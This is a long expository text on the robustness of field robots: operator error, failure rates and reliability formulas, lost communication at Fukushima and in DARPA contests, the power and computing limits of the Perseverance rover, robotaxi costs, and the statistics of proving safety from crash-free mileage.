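In Murphy's model, operators are likely to make mistakes when a mission demands more attention than they can give. The demands come from the task itself, from perceiving a distant place through a screen, and from coordinating with others. Stress and lack of sleep reduce how much an operator can handle, so a job that is easy in training can become too much in an emergency.

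At the Kilauea eruption in 2018, Murphy's team worked for more than 24 hours over 17 and 18 May. Even the night before, they had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone did not record its pictures correctly on the first two flights. They suspected a setup mistake, and the third flight worked after they checked each step more carefully. Murphy says the only change from the previous two days was the crew's tiredness, but concedes a software error could have been responsible.

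Another error occurred during the response to Hurricane Michael that October, although the crews kept regular hours. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas, and one had chosen an area that overlapped the other's. Their drones ended up in the overlap at the same time and height. One of the squads noticed, changed altitude and broke off its mission, but it's unclear whether the other saw the danger. Better sleep might have helped, but so would checking the two flight plans for overlap.

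Murphy concludes that the physical and psychological effects of an emergency may be the main source of human error. This is plausible but weakly supported, because the evidence is a handful of incidents at two disasters, with no comparison with rested crews doing the same work. Some of the advice is sound even if that conclusion is wrong. Crews should have rest periods where the emergency allows, a place to practise before the mission, and no unnecessary new technology. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone manufacturer issued a compulsory software update that contained a dangerous bug.

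### One supervisor for several robots

At Kilauea, each squad had two or three people: a pilot, someone to watch the sky and, in two of the three squads, a data manager. In newer systems, one person can supervise several robots because the robots do more on their own. The rules of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, allowed each team a single human supervisor for all its robots, so the robots had to explore by themselves and send back possible finds for the supervisor to check. In the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, also in 2021, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots by giving orders to groups of them.

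The fan-out formula explains why this is possible. A robot that explores for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of six, so one person can supervise six such robots. If a robot needs constant attention, the limit is one. With both a driver and a searcher, as Murphy recommends for rubble, the limit is half a robot per person. Better navigation would free the driver, but someone would still have to look at the pictures unless software could reliably recognise a half-buried survivor.

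Six robots in one building are also exposed to the same hazards. An aftershock could fill every passage with dust and leave all six needing help at once, and the last would wait five minutes. In a search for survivors, the supervisor would need to know which robot to help first.

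## Breakdowns and lost communication in disaster robots

A supervisor can help a robot only while it is working and in contact. Robots often break down or lose contact inside damaged buildings, and the hazard that keeps rescuers out usually keeps repair crews out too.

### How often field robots fail

The standard figures on breakdowns are more than 20 years old. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) presented two years of failure data from 13 robots of seven models. The mean time between failures (MTBF) was 8 hours, and the robots were fit for use less than half the time. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles. One covered the robots that searched the World Trade Center in 2001, another covered regular use of 13 robots over two years, and the other eight covered field tests at Fort Leonard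 Wood, a US Army base. The MTBF in these settings was between 6 and 20 hours.

The range is wide partly because it depends on what counts as a failure. In her master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), Carlson examined 44 failures from 13 studies and developed a way to classify them.

| Question | Possible answers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the failure? | A physical fault or a human error | Effectors and control systems were the most common physical causes |
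| Did the robot's task have to stop? | Yes or no | Yes, for 94 per cent of the failures in one study |
| Could the crew repair it in the field? | Yes or no | Yes, for two-thirds of the failures in two studies |

Effectors are the parts a robot uses to move or handle things, such as tracks, wheels and arms. Among the human errors, slips, such as pressing the wrong button, were more common than mistakes, such as deliberately sending a robot into a gap that is too narrow.

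No single repair would have solved the problem, because effectors caused half of the failures in one study and the control system caused 54 per cent in another. Carlson and Murphy also found that manufacturers had designed many robots for a narrow range of conditions. Murphy explains in Donaldson's *Rescue bots*, an interview from early 2025, that water in rubble turns concrete dust into an acidic slurry that eats away at cameras and moving parts.

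The MTBF gives the odds of completing a mission if failures occur at a constant average rate. In any short interval Δt, the chance of a failure is then Δt / MTBF. Multiplying the chances of getting through all the intervals up to time t gives

P(no failure by time t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

With an MTBF of 8 hours, the chance that a robot lasts a four-hour mission is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. The chance rises from 51 to 82 per cent as the MTBF increases from 6 to 20 hours. With two robots and an MTBF of 8 hours, the chance that at least one lasts the mission is 85 per cent. This assumes that the robots fail independently, which may not hold if both have to cross the same slippery rails.

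Reliability improved somewhat in the next data set. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, covered 15 robots over three years and found an MTBF of 24 hours, three times the earlier figure. However, availability was still only 54 per cent. Availability is usually calculated as

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average downtime)

By this formula, the earlier robots were out of use for more than 8 hours per failure and the later group for about 20, so longer downtime cancelled out most of the gain. According to the follow-up study, the times also varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures reliably. The survival figures above therefore illustrate how quickly the odds fall but are not a forecast for any particular robot.

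More recent robots have done much better in easier places. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a robot that patrolled a research facility for 49 days in 2023, with an average of 78 hours between interventions, not counting minor ones. By the same formula, it would have a 95 per cent chance of running for four hours without intervention. But the interventions came in clusters, so the failure rate was not constant. If all ten failures in an 80-hour trial happen on one day, the MTBF is still 8 hours, but the robot would run without failure on any other day. Several of the interventions came from the same positioning fault, which appeared only after the robot had run long enough for heat to slow the processor, so a short test would probably have missed it.

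Computing faults were also prominent in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots and 9,834 task attempts. Of 30 fault incidents, 19 began with a computer or network and nine with hardware. Neither of these newer studies involved rubble, water or smoke, so they don't show how long modern hardware would last in a collapsed building.

### Why radio fades and cables snag

Engineers measure radio losses in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. If a robot's signal has 40 dB to spare in the open and each thick concrete wall weakens it by 15 dB, two walls leave 10 dB to spare and a third cuts the robot off. Doubling the distance in open space weakens the signal by only 6 dB, so a robot can drive a long way without trouble and then lose contact by turning one corner. One round of a 2020 robot contest was held in a nuclear plant that had never operated,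 where the walls were two metres of lead and concrete. Radio could not get through them, according to CSIRO's Data61, an Australian research group that competed there.

A cable keeps a robot in contact behind any wall. It can also supply power, and a strong one lets the crew lower the robot down a shaft and haul it out. After a mine collapse at Crandall Canyon, Utah, in 2007, rescuers lowered a small tracked robot on a tether down a borehole 22 centimetres wide. The line behind a robot can also help survivors. CRASAR's *Robot Assistant Lifeguard* reports experiments in which a small robot carried a water tube to a trapped person.

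Friction is the main drawback. When a robot drags a cable around corners, the force it needs grows exponentially:

pull needed = drag at the entrance × exp(μ · θ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction and θ the total angle, in radians, through which the cable bends. With μ = 0.4, each right-angled corner almost doubles the force. If the drag on the cable is 5 newtons at the entrance, the robot has to pull with about 62 newtons after four corners, roughly the weight of 6 kilograms. A robot can avoid this by carrying the reel and laying the cable out behind it. On the way back, it has to wind the cable in or drive over it, and debris may have trapped the cable by then.

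### Robots at Fukushima Daiichi

Robots have faced both problems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. Researchers had designed Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, for radio control, but added a communication cable before it entered the reactor buildings that June because the thick walls would have blocked the signal. Quince took pictures and measured radiation on several missions. On 20 October 2011, its cable failed while it was returning from the upper floors of the Unit 2 building, and the operators had to leave it on the third floor. Software that could retrace the route without help might have brought it out, if the cable wasn't holding it in place.

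Nearer the melted fuel, radiation limits how long electronics last. It builds up electric charge in chips and darkens lenses, and the damage depends largely on the total dose. A camera that can tolerate 1,000 sieverts would last 100 hours at 10 sieverts an hour but two hours at 500. In February 2017, operators withdrew a cleaning robot from Unit 2 after about two hours because its camera image was darkening. A week later they sent in Scorpion, a robot with a camera on a raised tail, to look beneath the reactor. Engineers had prepared Scorpion for the radiation, but it jammed on debris before it got there, and the operators cut its cable and abandoned it.

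The first removal of melted fuel used a telescopic device instead of a free-moving robot. Workers pushed it in from outside, so they could pull it out if its electronics failed. They still had to call off the first attempt in August 2024 because the push pipes were in the wrong order, and in September the cameras stopped sending pictures. In November the device brought out about 0.7 grams, and another 0.2 grams followed in April 2025. The three reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of fuel debris, so the two samples were about a billionth of the total. In July 2025, the plant's operator, TEPCO, said full-scale removal would not begin before the 2037 financial year.

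### The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015

Fukushima prompted DARPA, the US military's research agency, to hold a contest for robots that could do physical work in a damaged plant. In the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC), held in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each. The tasks were to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs.

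Three of the 23 teams scored all eight points. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, ahead of the American research institute IHMC (50:26) and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue (55:15). MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* describes other robots that walked into walls, missed the objects they were trying to grasp or fell over.

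DARPA degraded the link between robots and operators to imitate a disaster like Fukushima, according to a Slashdot post, *Why So Many Robots Struggled With the DARPA Challenge*. For the indoor tasks, the only constant connection carried 9,600 bits per second, so a single 50-kilobyte picture would take 42 seconds to send. A much faster connection worked only in short bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. Operators therefore could not steer every movement by live video, and the robots had to carry out on their own whole actions such as taking a step or reaching for a handle.

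The fullest account of what went wrong is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues), which draws on videos and teams' voluntary reports on their own runs. All of the top six teams made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. In one run described in *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the robot also got caught on debris. The crew had not practised for this, and the robot's motors overheated while they tried to free it. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but time pressure seems to have affected the people operating the robots.

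The robots also coped badly with small differences from practice. A slightly longer drill bit caused problems for KAIST, the eventual winner. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. Three teams had software bugs that caused falls or other trouble, despite extensive testing in simulation and on copies of the course. Hardware was also unreliable. Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, used Atlas, a two-legged Boston Dynamics robot that ran for hours or at most days between failures. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, but the team had planned to use the drill with two hands. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that they should have prepared for broken parts instead of hoping for repairs.

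Most of the humanoid robots fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that Atlas was too top-heavy, and its arms too weak, for it to get up. In a real disaster, a fall would usually have ended the mission, because nobody could have gone in to lift the robot.

WPI-CMU avoided falls by having the robot stop when it was about to lose its balance. To detect this, software can calculate the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest:

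capture point = x + v · √(z / g)

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, z its height above the ground and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 1 metre up and moving forward at 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is about 10 centimetres ahead of it. If the toes reach only 8 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot will tip over them unless it takes a step or something pushes it back. The centre of mass is still above the feet at this point, so a check of position alone would detect the fall too late.

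WPI-CMU's version also allowed for outside forces. During a rehearsal, the cage around the robot's head caught on a door frame. The software detected the sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. Another time, the robot was about to push itself over with the drill when the software froze it, and an operator moved it back to a stable posture. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) presents automatic stopping followed by human recovery as the team's main protection against disaster.

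The evidence comes from the team's own reports, and the team had an interest in showing that its cautious approach worked. Still, its members are frank about their mistakes and concede that no robot in the contest could have handled the actual conditions at Fukushima. They mainly recommend improving the interface between people and robots, for example with fewer options on the screen and a very large stop button. A better interface would have prevented many of the errors in 2015, but it requires a working communication link, even if a slow one.

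### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge of 2021

Robots in DARPA's next disaster-response contest often had no communication link at all. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022) describes the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. The course combined mine-like tunnels, a mock subway station and a cave. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 "artefacts", including mannequins, mobile phones, backpacks and rooms filled with gas. Teams scored a point for each report that correctly identified an artefact and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. They could submit only 45 reports, so they could not simply guess.

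| Team | Artefacts scored | What stopped its robots |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | A passage closed and trapped a robot that was out of contact |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | Two walking robots fell, and a tracked robot lost a track |
| MARBLE | 18 | Tight passages, stairs leading down and slippery rock |
| CoSTAR | 13 | Device failures in the robots' locomotion systems |

The best teams tied, each missing 17 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS won the tiebreak and 2 million dollars because it had scored its last point earlier. Team Explorer scored 17, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and the other two teams 2 each.

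Many robots carried relay nodes, small radios that they could drop to pass signals back to the base. Every extra node is another possible point of failure. If each works 95 per cent of the time, a chain of five works only 77 per cent of the time, unless the signal can skip a dead node. CSIRO Data61 had software that could drop nodes automatically but did not use it in the contest, because a node might have blocked a narrow tunnel. In an earlier round, one of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's robots snapped off all of its nodes in a tight turn because the software's model of the robot's shape did not include them, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021). The robot happened to be within range anyway, so the network was not affected.

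CERBERUS dropped only three of its eight nodes. Its supervisor was too busy to decide where to put the rest, and the team could rely on its robots to explore beyond radio range. The supervisor gave each robot a time budget of 5 to 13 minutes, after which it had to turn back. With a budget of 10 minutes, a robot could be away for 20 minutes before it delivered what it had found. Longer budgets would have let the robots go deeper, but the supervisor would have learned of their finds later and might have lost more data if a robot broke down. Tranzatto and colleagues believe that the short trips were worthwhile, though they had no run with longer ones for comparison.

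Robots could also carry data for one another. One of CSIRO Data61's walking robots climbed a flight of stairs and explored a subway platform while out of contact. When it came back into range about half an hour into the run, it brought part of the data from another walking robot, which had fallen in the cave.

Doors and rubble that moved during the run gave the clearest test of how the robots worked without a communication link. Two CERBERUS robots were retracing their routes as part of a recovery routine when they found the way back blocked. Only the human supervisor could cancel the routine. One robot was within radio range, so he stopped the routine and sent the robot elsewhere. The other was out of range, and he did not know what had happened to it. It stayed stuck behind the obstacle for the rest of the run, though it still worked. A time limit on the routine, after which the robot looked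 for another way out, might have freed it. The designers had assumed that the route back would stay open, which is risky in a building that may still be collapsing.

Difficulty in moving around made the third-placed team, MARBLE, miss five times as many artefacts as lost communication did. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) accounts for all 40 artefacts. The robots never got near 15 of them, mainly because of tight spaces, slippery ground and stairs. They saw another three in places from which they could not send a message. The supervisor received information about three more but missed them because he had too much to do, and the team reported one too far from its true position. The team scored the remaining 18.

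The radio link was still valuable because it let the supervisor watch live video and find five of the 18 objects after the detection software had missed them. Without those five points, the team would have finished level with CoSTAR and behind Explorer. No path planner failure required a person to take over a robot, so on this course the software was better at moving the robots than at recognising objects.

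One MARBLE robot slipped on wet-looking rock that DARPA had deliberately made slippery, and many of the people who later walked the course fell there too. After the fall, the robot lost track of its position and added a long, nonexistent corridor to the map. In a real search, rescuers might have planned a route through it. The software could not detect a fall, so it could not get the robot up or stop it from adding to the map.

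### What robots did in recent disasters

Disaster robots have advanced faster in contests than in everyday use. Murphy says in Donaldson's interview that fire and rescue services often rely on ground robots donated by the military, and that adoption has been "glacially slow". Because major disasters are rare, a robot may sit unused for years until nobody knows how to operate it, which she says happened in a couple of nuclear disasters. She also says a robot has to be running within about 20 minutes, or its team won't get invited to the next disaster.

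The robots have also had little chance to save anyone. CRASAR points out that the robots at the World Trade Center found no survivors, but that there were none left to find. NSF's *Robots to the rescue*, written after floods in Texas in 2015, says that robots had not yet saved a life in a disaster. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a team from Singapore searched rubble with live cockroaches carrying small cameras and steering electronics. Insects can get into gaps that would stop a tracked robot, and their legs need no motors, but the team found no survivors either. A search without a rescue provides no evidence that the method works, though it doesn't prove the method useless, since the searched spaces may have held no survivors.

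Drones have been far more widely useful, mostly for mapping and inspection, and software can greatly reduce the time needed to review their images. In the Texas floods, one 20-minute flight produced about 800 photographs, each of which took at least a minute to inspect, for a total of more than 13 hours. Software that could safely rule out 70 per cent of them would cut that to about four hours. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, Murphy's colleagues used a learned model to assess damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. This is the best evidence so far that an automated function helped in a real disaster, although its speed does not show that aid reached anyone sooner or that the assessments were right.

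Drones can also make a disaster worse. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a privately flown drone hit a firefighting aircraft, tore a hole in its wing and put it out of service while the fires were still burning. The drone was not part of the rescue effort, but official drones share the same crowded airspace.

In 2023, DARPA began its Triage Challenge, which tests how well robots can assess injured people after finding them. Teams send drones and ground robots among people acting as casualties to detect heavy bleeding, breathing trouble and other signs of injury from a distance, so that medics can treat the worst cases first. The contest can measure how often the robots are right. To find out whether they would save lives, researchers would also have to compare how soon the most badly injured get treatment with and without the robots.

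## Power, computing, staff and money

Most safeguards that make a robot more robust use energy, time or money. A second sensor draws power, a more thorough check of the path takes computing time, and a person watching a robot's video can't do another job at the same time. The benefit of each extra safeguard also shrinks quickly. If a part fails on one mission in 100 and its spare fails independently at the same rate, the robot loses both on one mission in 10,000. The spare therefore prevents 99 failures in 10,000 missions. A second spare costs the same as the first but prevents only about one more.

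### A rover on 110 watts

Perseverance runs on a generator that turns the heat of decaying plutonium into about 110 watts of electricity. According to JPL's *Power*, the output falls by a few per cent a year, while the rover's demand can reach 900 watts during science work. Two batteries cover the difference. The generator produces about 2,700 watt-hours per Martian day, enough for three hours at 900 watts.

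Driving needs less than 200 watts, according to NASA's *Rover Components*, and uses a small share of the rover's total energy. Over half the generator's output goes to essential loads, such as the core electronics, the radio and the heaters that keep the rover from freezing. The rest has to cover science, driving, warming up the motors and keeping the main computer on.

In October 2023, the rover began scheduling its own activities. Until then, it had followed a timetable from Earth that allowed for the slowest likely case at every step. The new software starts an activity early if the previous one finishes early, and cancels the heating for any activity that a fault rules out. Verma and colleagues report that the software saved about 10 per cent of the generator's output in the first year and added nearly 800 metres of driving.

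The rover used only about half of the saved energy and had to discard the rest, partly because planners on Earth relied on a cautious model of energy use. The discarded energy was more than twice what the rover used for all its driving in that period. The batteries never came close to the minimum charge the team allowed, and the unused margin would have powered almost two more hours of driving, or over 200 metres. A reserve protects the rover from surprises, but too large a reserve reduces how far it can drive and how much science it can do.

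### Slow processors and a second computer

Perseverance's main processor is a RAD750, a chip hardened against radiation. NASA gives its speed as up to 200 megahertz, while Verma and colleagues say it runs at 133. Both speeds are far below an ordinary phone's. Input reported a price of 200,000 dollars, which is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the 2.7 billion dollars that NASA expected to spend on the mission. The chip's slowness matters more than its price, and is why the rover checks its paths with ACE's quick bounds instead of an exact calculation. The rover also carries an identical spare of its main computer, which is normally asleep.

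The separate computer that processes images during drives has another RAD750 and a chip with circuits that engineers can configure for the task. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) describes how this computer first guided the landing in February 2021. Earlier rovers had to stop to assess the ground. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, halted every 13 centimetres, and Spirit and Opportunity could go up to 50 centimetres between halts.

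Perseverance loses much less speed than Curiosity when it drives itself. Curiosity loses 89 per cent of its speed when it uses obstacle avoidance and visual odometry. By September 2024, Perseverance had averaged 108.8 metres an hour when driving without images and 91.8 when avoiding obstacles, a loss of 16 per cent. The comparison is rough, since Perseverance had driven only 316 metres without images, perhaps on easier ground, but a difference this large is hard to explain by terrain alone. Verma and colleagues say the team often chooses autonomous driving because it slows the rover so little.

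The rover also has one much faster processor, a commercial 2-gigahertz chip that JPL installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The software that matches panoramas to orbital maps now runs on it. Engineers first tested the approach on Mars in July 2023, but the rover did not use it in normal operations until February 2026. The chip was already on board, and much of the delay came from updating software tools on Earth and testing the whole system to make sure that the new function would not disturb the old ones.

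### Driving time against science time

"More time driving means less time for science," Tyler Del Sesto told JPL after Perseverance crossed the Snowdrift Peak boulder field. He thought the rover had saved 12 sols compared with Curiosity. If NASA's $2.7 billion is spread over the planned minimum of one Martian year, or 669 sols, each sol cost about $4 million and the 12 saved were worth nearly $50 million. The scientists gained time with the rover, but NASA did not get the money back because it had spent most of it before the landing.

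A rover can lose many sols when its software can't find a route. Between March and May 2024, Perseverance was on ground too complex for its planner, so human drivers took it only as far as they could safely see. They averaged 42.9 metres per drive over 35 drives, compared with 129.6 metres for the mission's autonomous drives. At the autonomous rate, the same distance would have taken 12 drives. This comparison overstates how many drives the software saves, because people took over where the ground was hardest.

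The team can also save sols by accepting more risk where a failure would only lose time. Before the rover grinds a patch of rock clean for its instruments, engineers have to check that the arm, drill and instruments will fit. A new tool on Earth cut this check from hours to seconds and removed one of the three planning cycles that each patch had required. Because it had fewer close-up pictures, the team accepted 87 per cent confidence, instead of 99.7, that the drill would land where expected. It kept the 99.7 per cent requirement for anything that could damage the hardware. The first six patches under the new rules went without trouble, but six are too few to show how often the looser margin will fail.

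### Staff and spare parts

On 7 February 2024, JPL laid off 570 employees and contractors, including nine from the team that worked on Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling. A planned departure a week later brought the team's losses to 17.2 per cent of its staff. The team still filled every daily shift for the rest of the month by putting off longer-term work, such as investigating a noise in the arm of the rover's twin on Earth and developing a way to study rocks right after an autonomous drive without waiting for people to check the ground.

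The rover's daily activity therefore gives little warning that a team has become too small. Replacing people is slow because new members need 2 to 12 months of half-time training, and rover drivers need the longest. Spare parts are also scarce. In summer 2024, engineers took wheel motors from the rover's twin on Earth for tests that future missions needed. This left the twin unable to drive, although the team needs it to test new driving software before the software is sent to Mars.

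### Electricity for a car's computers

A robotaxi can recharge every day, so its computers can draw far more power than a rover's. But they still have to fit in the trunk and run off the car's battery, as Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) points out. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* reports that Waymo increased its cars' raw computing power twentyfold in eight years to make them react faster, and that redundancy is one of the company's design requirements.

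Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions such computers could cause if self-driving cars became common worldwide. Their formula is

G = α · N · P · Q · I

where G is the emissions in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year, N the number of cars, P the power of each car's computer in watts, Q the hours each car drives per day, and I the grams emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The constant α, 3.65 × 10⁻⁷, converts the units. With one billion cars, 840-watt computers and one hour of driving a day, the result is about 0.14 billion tonnes, as much as the researchers attribute to all data centres in 2018.

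Repeating the calculation gives 307 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a billion cars × 0.84 kilowatts × 365 hours). Emissions of 0.14 billion tonnes would then require about 457 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the world average at the time. The researchers put the data centres' electricity use at 205 terawatt-hours, which would emit about 0.09 billion tonnes at the same rate. Their emissions figure for data centres must therefore include other sources or assume dirtier electricity. On electricity use alone, the cars would match the data centres at about 560 watts each.

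The estimate leaves out the cars' sensors, the manufacture of the hardware and the training of the neural networks. In one scenario for 2050, self-driving cars have 95 per cent of the market and workloads double every three years. Hardware efficiency would then have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the data centres' 2018 level, compared with every 2.8 years on the trend at the time. Developers could also use smaller models, but MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars* notes that giving up accuracy to save energy could make the cars less safe.

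The actual fleet is still tiny by comparison. If 4,500 robotaxis each used 1 kilowatt for 16 hours a day, they would consume 26 gigawatt-hours a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated total. Waymo says it buys renewable electricity in several cities, so a world-average emissions figure may not apply to its cars.

There are few independent measurements of how much power these computers use. Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured a laboratory set-up with a computer, a lidar, a stereo camera and two thermal cameras. Without running any AI, it drew 85 watts when idle and 108 watts when recording data. The lidar used more power than the computer. Peltonen also cites estimates from companies and industry observers that robotaxi-level computing uses 800 to 1,000 watts.

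Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 watts would raise an electric car's energy use by about 5 per cent. That is right on a motorway, but the share depends on speed, because a computer uses energy by the hour and not by the kilometre:

extra energy per 100 km = P · 100 / v

A 1-kilowatt computer uses 1 kilowatt-hour over 100 kilometres at 100 km/h, which adds 5 to 7 per cent to the 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours an electric car typically needs for that distance. In city traffic at 20 km/h, it uses 5 kilowatt-hours over the same distance and adds between a quarter and a third. A robotaxi that spends most of its day in slow traffic therefore loses a much larger share of its range to the computer than a car driven mainly at motorway speed.

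### Sensors, vehicles and staff on the road

Waymo's sixth-generation driving hardware costs under 20,000 dollars per vehicle, less than half the cost of the previous generation, according to company figures in New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). The hardware includes 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to The Robot Report. The price does not include the car. When Waymo announced the hardware in 2024, it had not said what its vehicles cost to make.

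Even so, the figure shows why a company would pay for redundant sensors. About 4,500 cars making half a million trips a week average 16 trips each per day. At that rate, the hardware costs less than a dollar a trip if it lasts four years. Remote help, at no more than 1.8 minutes per trip, would cost under 90 cents if an agent cost 30 dollars an hour. A safety driver at the same rate, in a car that runs 16 hours a day, would cost 30 dollars a trip. The wage and the four-year lifetime are assumptions, and the estimate excludes the car, the depots, the engineers and the crews who collect stranded vehicles. But a company could double its sensors and still save a great deal by removing the driver.

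Spare staff are harder to justify. In the earlier power-cut example, 70 agents could support 800 cars on an ordinary day, but the power cut required 267. Keeping the extra 197 on duty around the clock would cost about 142,000 dollars a day at 30 dollars an hour, or 11 dollars per trip. Nearly all of that would pay for people waiting for an event that might come once a year. This expense makes cheaper precautions attractive, such as agents on call or software that sends fewer requests. It also gives companies a reason to keep too few agents on duty, especially when others bear part of the burden of a delay.

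### Keeping a disaster robot ready

A robot searching rubble has to carry all its energy or drag a power cable. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that a small test robot drew 30 to 90 watts and used more power for computing than for its sensors or its motors. It was not a rescue robot, but the result suggests that extra software can shorten a mission as much as extra weight can.

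Moving cautiously also shortens a robot's range. Suppose a robot has a 200-watt-hour battery, its computer and sensors draw a steady 40 watts, and its motors draw 20 watts at half a metre per second. It can travel for 3.3 hours and cover 6 kilometres. At half the speed, with the motors drawing 10 watts, it runs for four hours but covers only 3.6 kilometres, because the computer and sensors still draw 40 watts. Disaster sites often have no mains electricity, so the crew also has to bring a way to recharge the battery.

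Murphy recommends a crew of two for a robot searching rubble, so a four-hour search would take eight person-hours, not counting travel, setup or cleaning.

Many rescue services rely on military donations, which cover only the purchase of a robot. For example, a robot might cost 60,000 dollars and last five years, with two operators who each train for ten days a year at 400 dollars a day. Training would then cost 40,000 dollars over the robot's life. If the service had one disaster suited to the robot in those five years, that mission would cost 100,000 dollars, or 40,000 if the robot was donated. Five services could share the robot and split the cost, but it might then be hours away when a building collapses.

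In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy says the technology changes about as fast as smartphones do, so a service that buys a robot now may own an outdated one by the time it is needed. The alternative is to improvise, as at the Crandall Canyon mine in 2007, where one company put together a robot for the job from existing technology and another operated it. Murphy normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because it could make things worse, but made an exception there because each part had already been proven.

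Between disasters, much of the support for response robots has come from research. DARPA has paid for contests, and university teams have taken robots to disasters, though Murphy had to fit this fieldwork around her teaching. Research support produces new machines and experienced researchers, but it does not give a local fire service a steady budget to train its own operators.

### Whether the money is well spent

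The case for autonomy is strongest where sending a person would be deadly or impossible. Six miners died at Crandall Canyon, and three rescue workers were later killed underground while trying to reach them. The robot in the borehole found no survivors, but nobody had to enter the mine to use it. Autonomy can also save the time of scarce experts. On Mars, this saving has been measured in planning cycles and metres driven. In disasters, the clearest example is software that sorts aerial pictures, which could save hours of work after a single flight.

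A rescue service with a fixed budget has to give something up to buy a robot, such as listening equipment or another trained crew. Past searches of rubble can't show which is the better purchase, since there may have been no survivors to find. A fair comparison would give similar services the same money for either robots or conventional equipment, then record how many people each found and how quickly. This could take decades because collapses are rare, so exercises with people acting as casualties are a more practical test.

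The objection has less force when the money could not have gone to rescue services. Cancelling a DARPA contest would not buy a fire department new equipment, and a city does not pay for Waymo's lidars. The more serious complaint about robotaxis is that companies leave the public to bear some of the burden of operating them. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, an ambulance crew and city dispatchers had to wait for Waymo. Public accounts give those delays in minutes, not dollars, and an estimate based on dispatchers' wages would leave out the most important harm, which is to a patient who waits.

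If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo says, they also spare cities some ambulance trips and hospital bills. But Waymo could answer its hotline faster without giving up any of the safety benefit, so even a large saving would not justify avoidable delays.

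## How robustness is tested and measured

Waymo bases its claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers on counts of crashes and miles driven. Serious crashes are so rare that even a record without any can prove very little. Rovers and disaster robots travel too little for this method, so engineers mostly test them on artificial terrain.

### What a record without crashes proves

Suppose a fleet has an unknown crash rate of λ per mile and its crashes are independent. The chance of getting through one mile without a crash is 1 − λ. The chance of getting through n miles is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−λn) when λ is small. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean record rules out every rate that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the one for which

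exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After a million miles without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as three per million miles. With one crash in that distance, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 per million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take 12.5 years.

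Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer. The random error in a count of k events is about √k, so the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died (1.96 / √96 = 0.2), which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go into service.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million, but the calculation applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

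### Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles

In October 2026 Tesla reported that its robotaxis in Texas and Florida had driven 3.11 million miles without a driver between 22 January and 18 October, and that nobody was injured, no airbag went off, and no car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). With no injuries over that distance, the upper limit of 3 / n is 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

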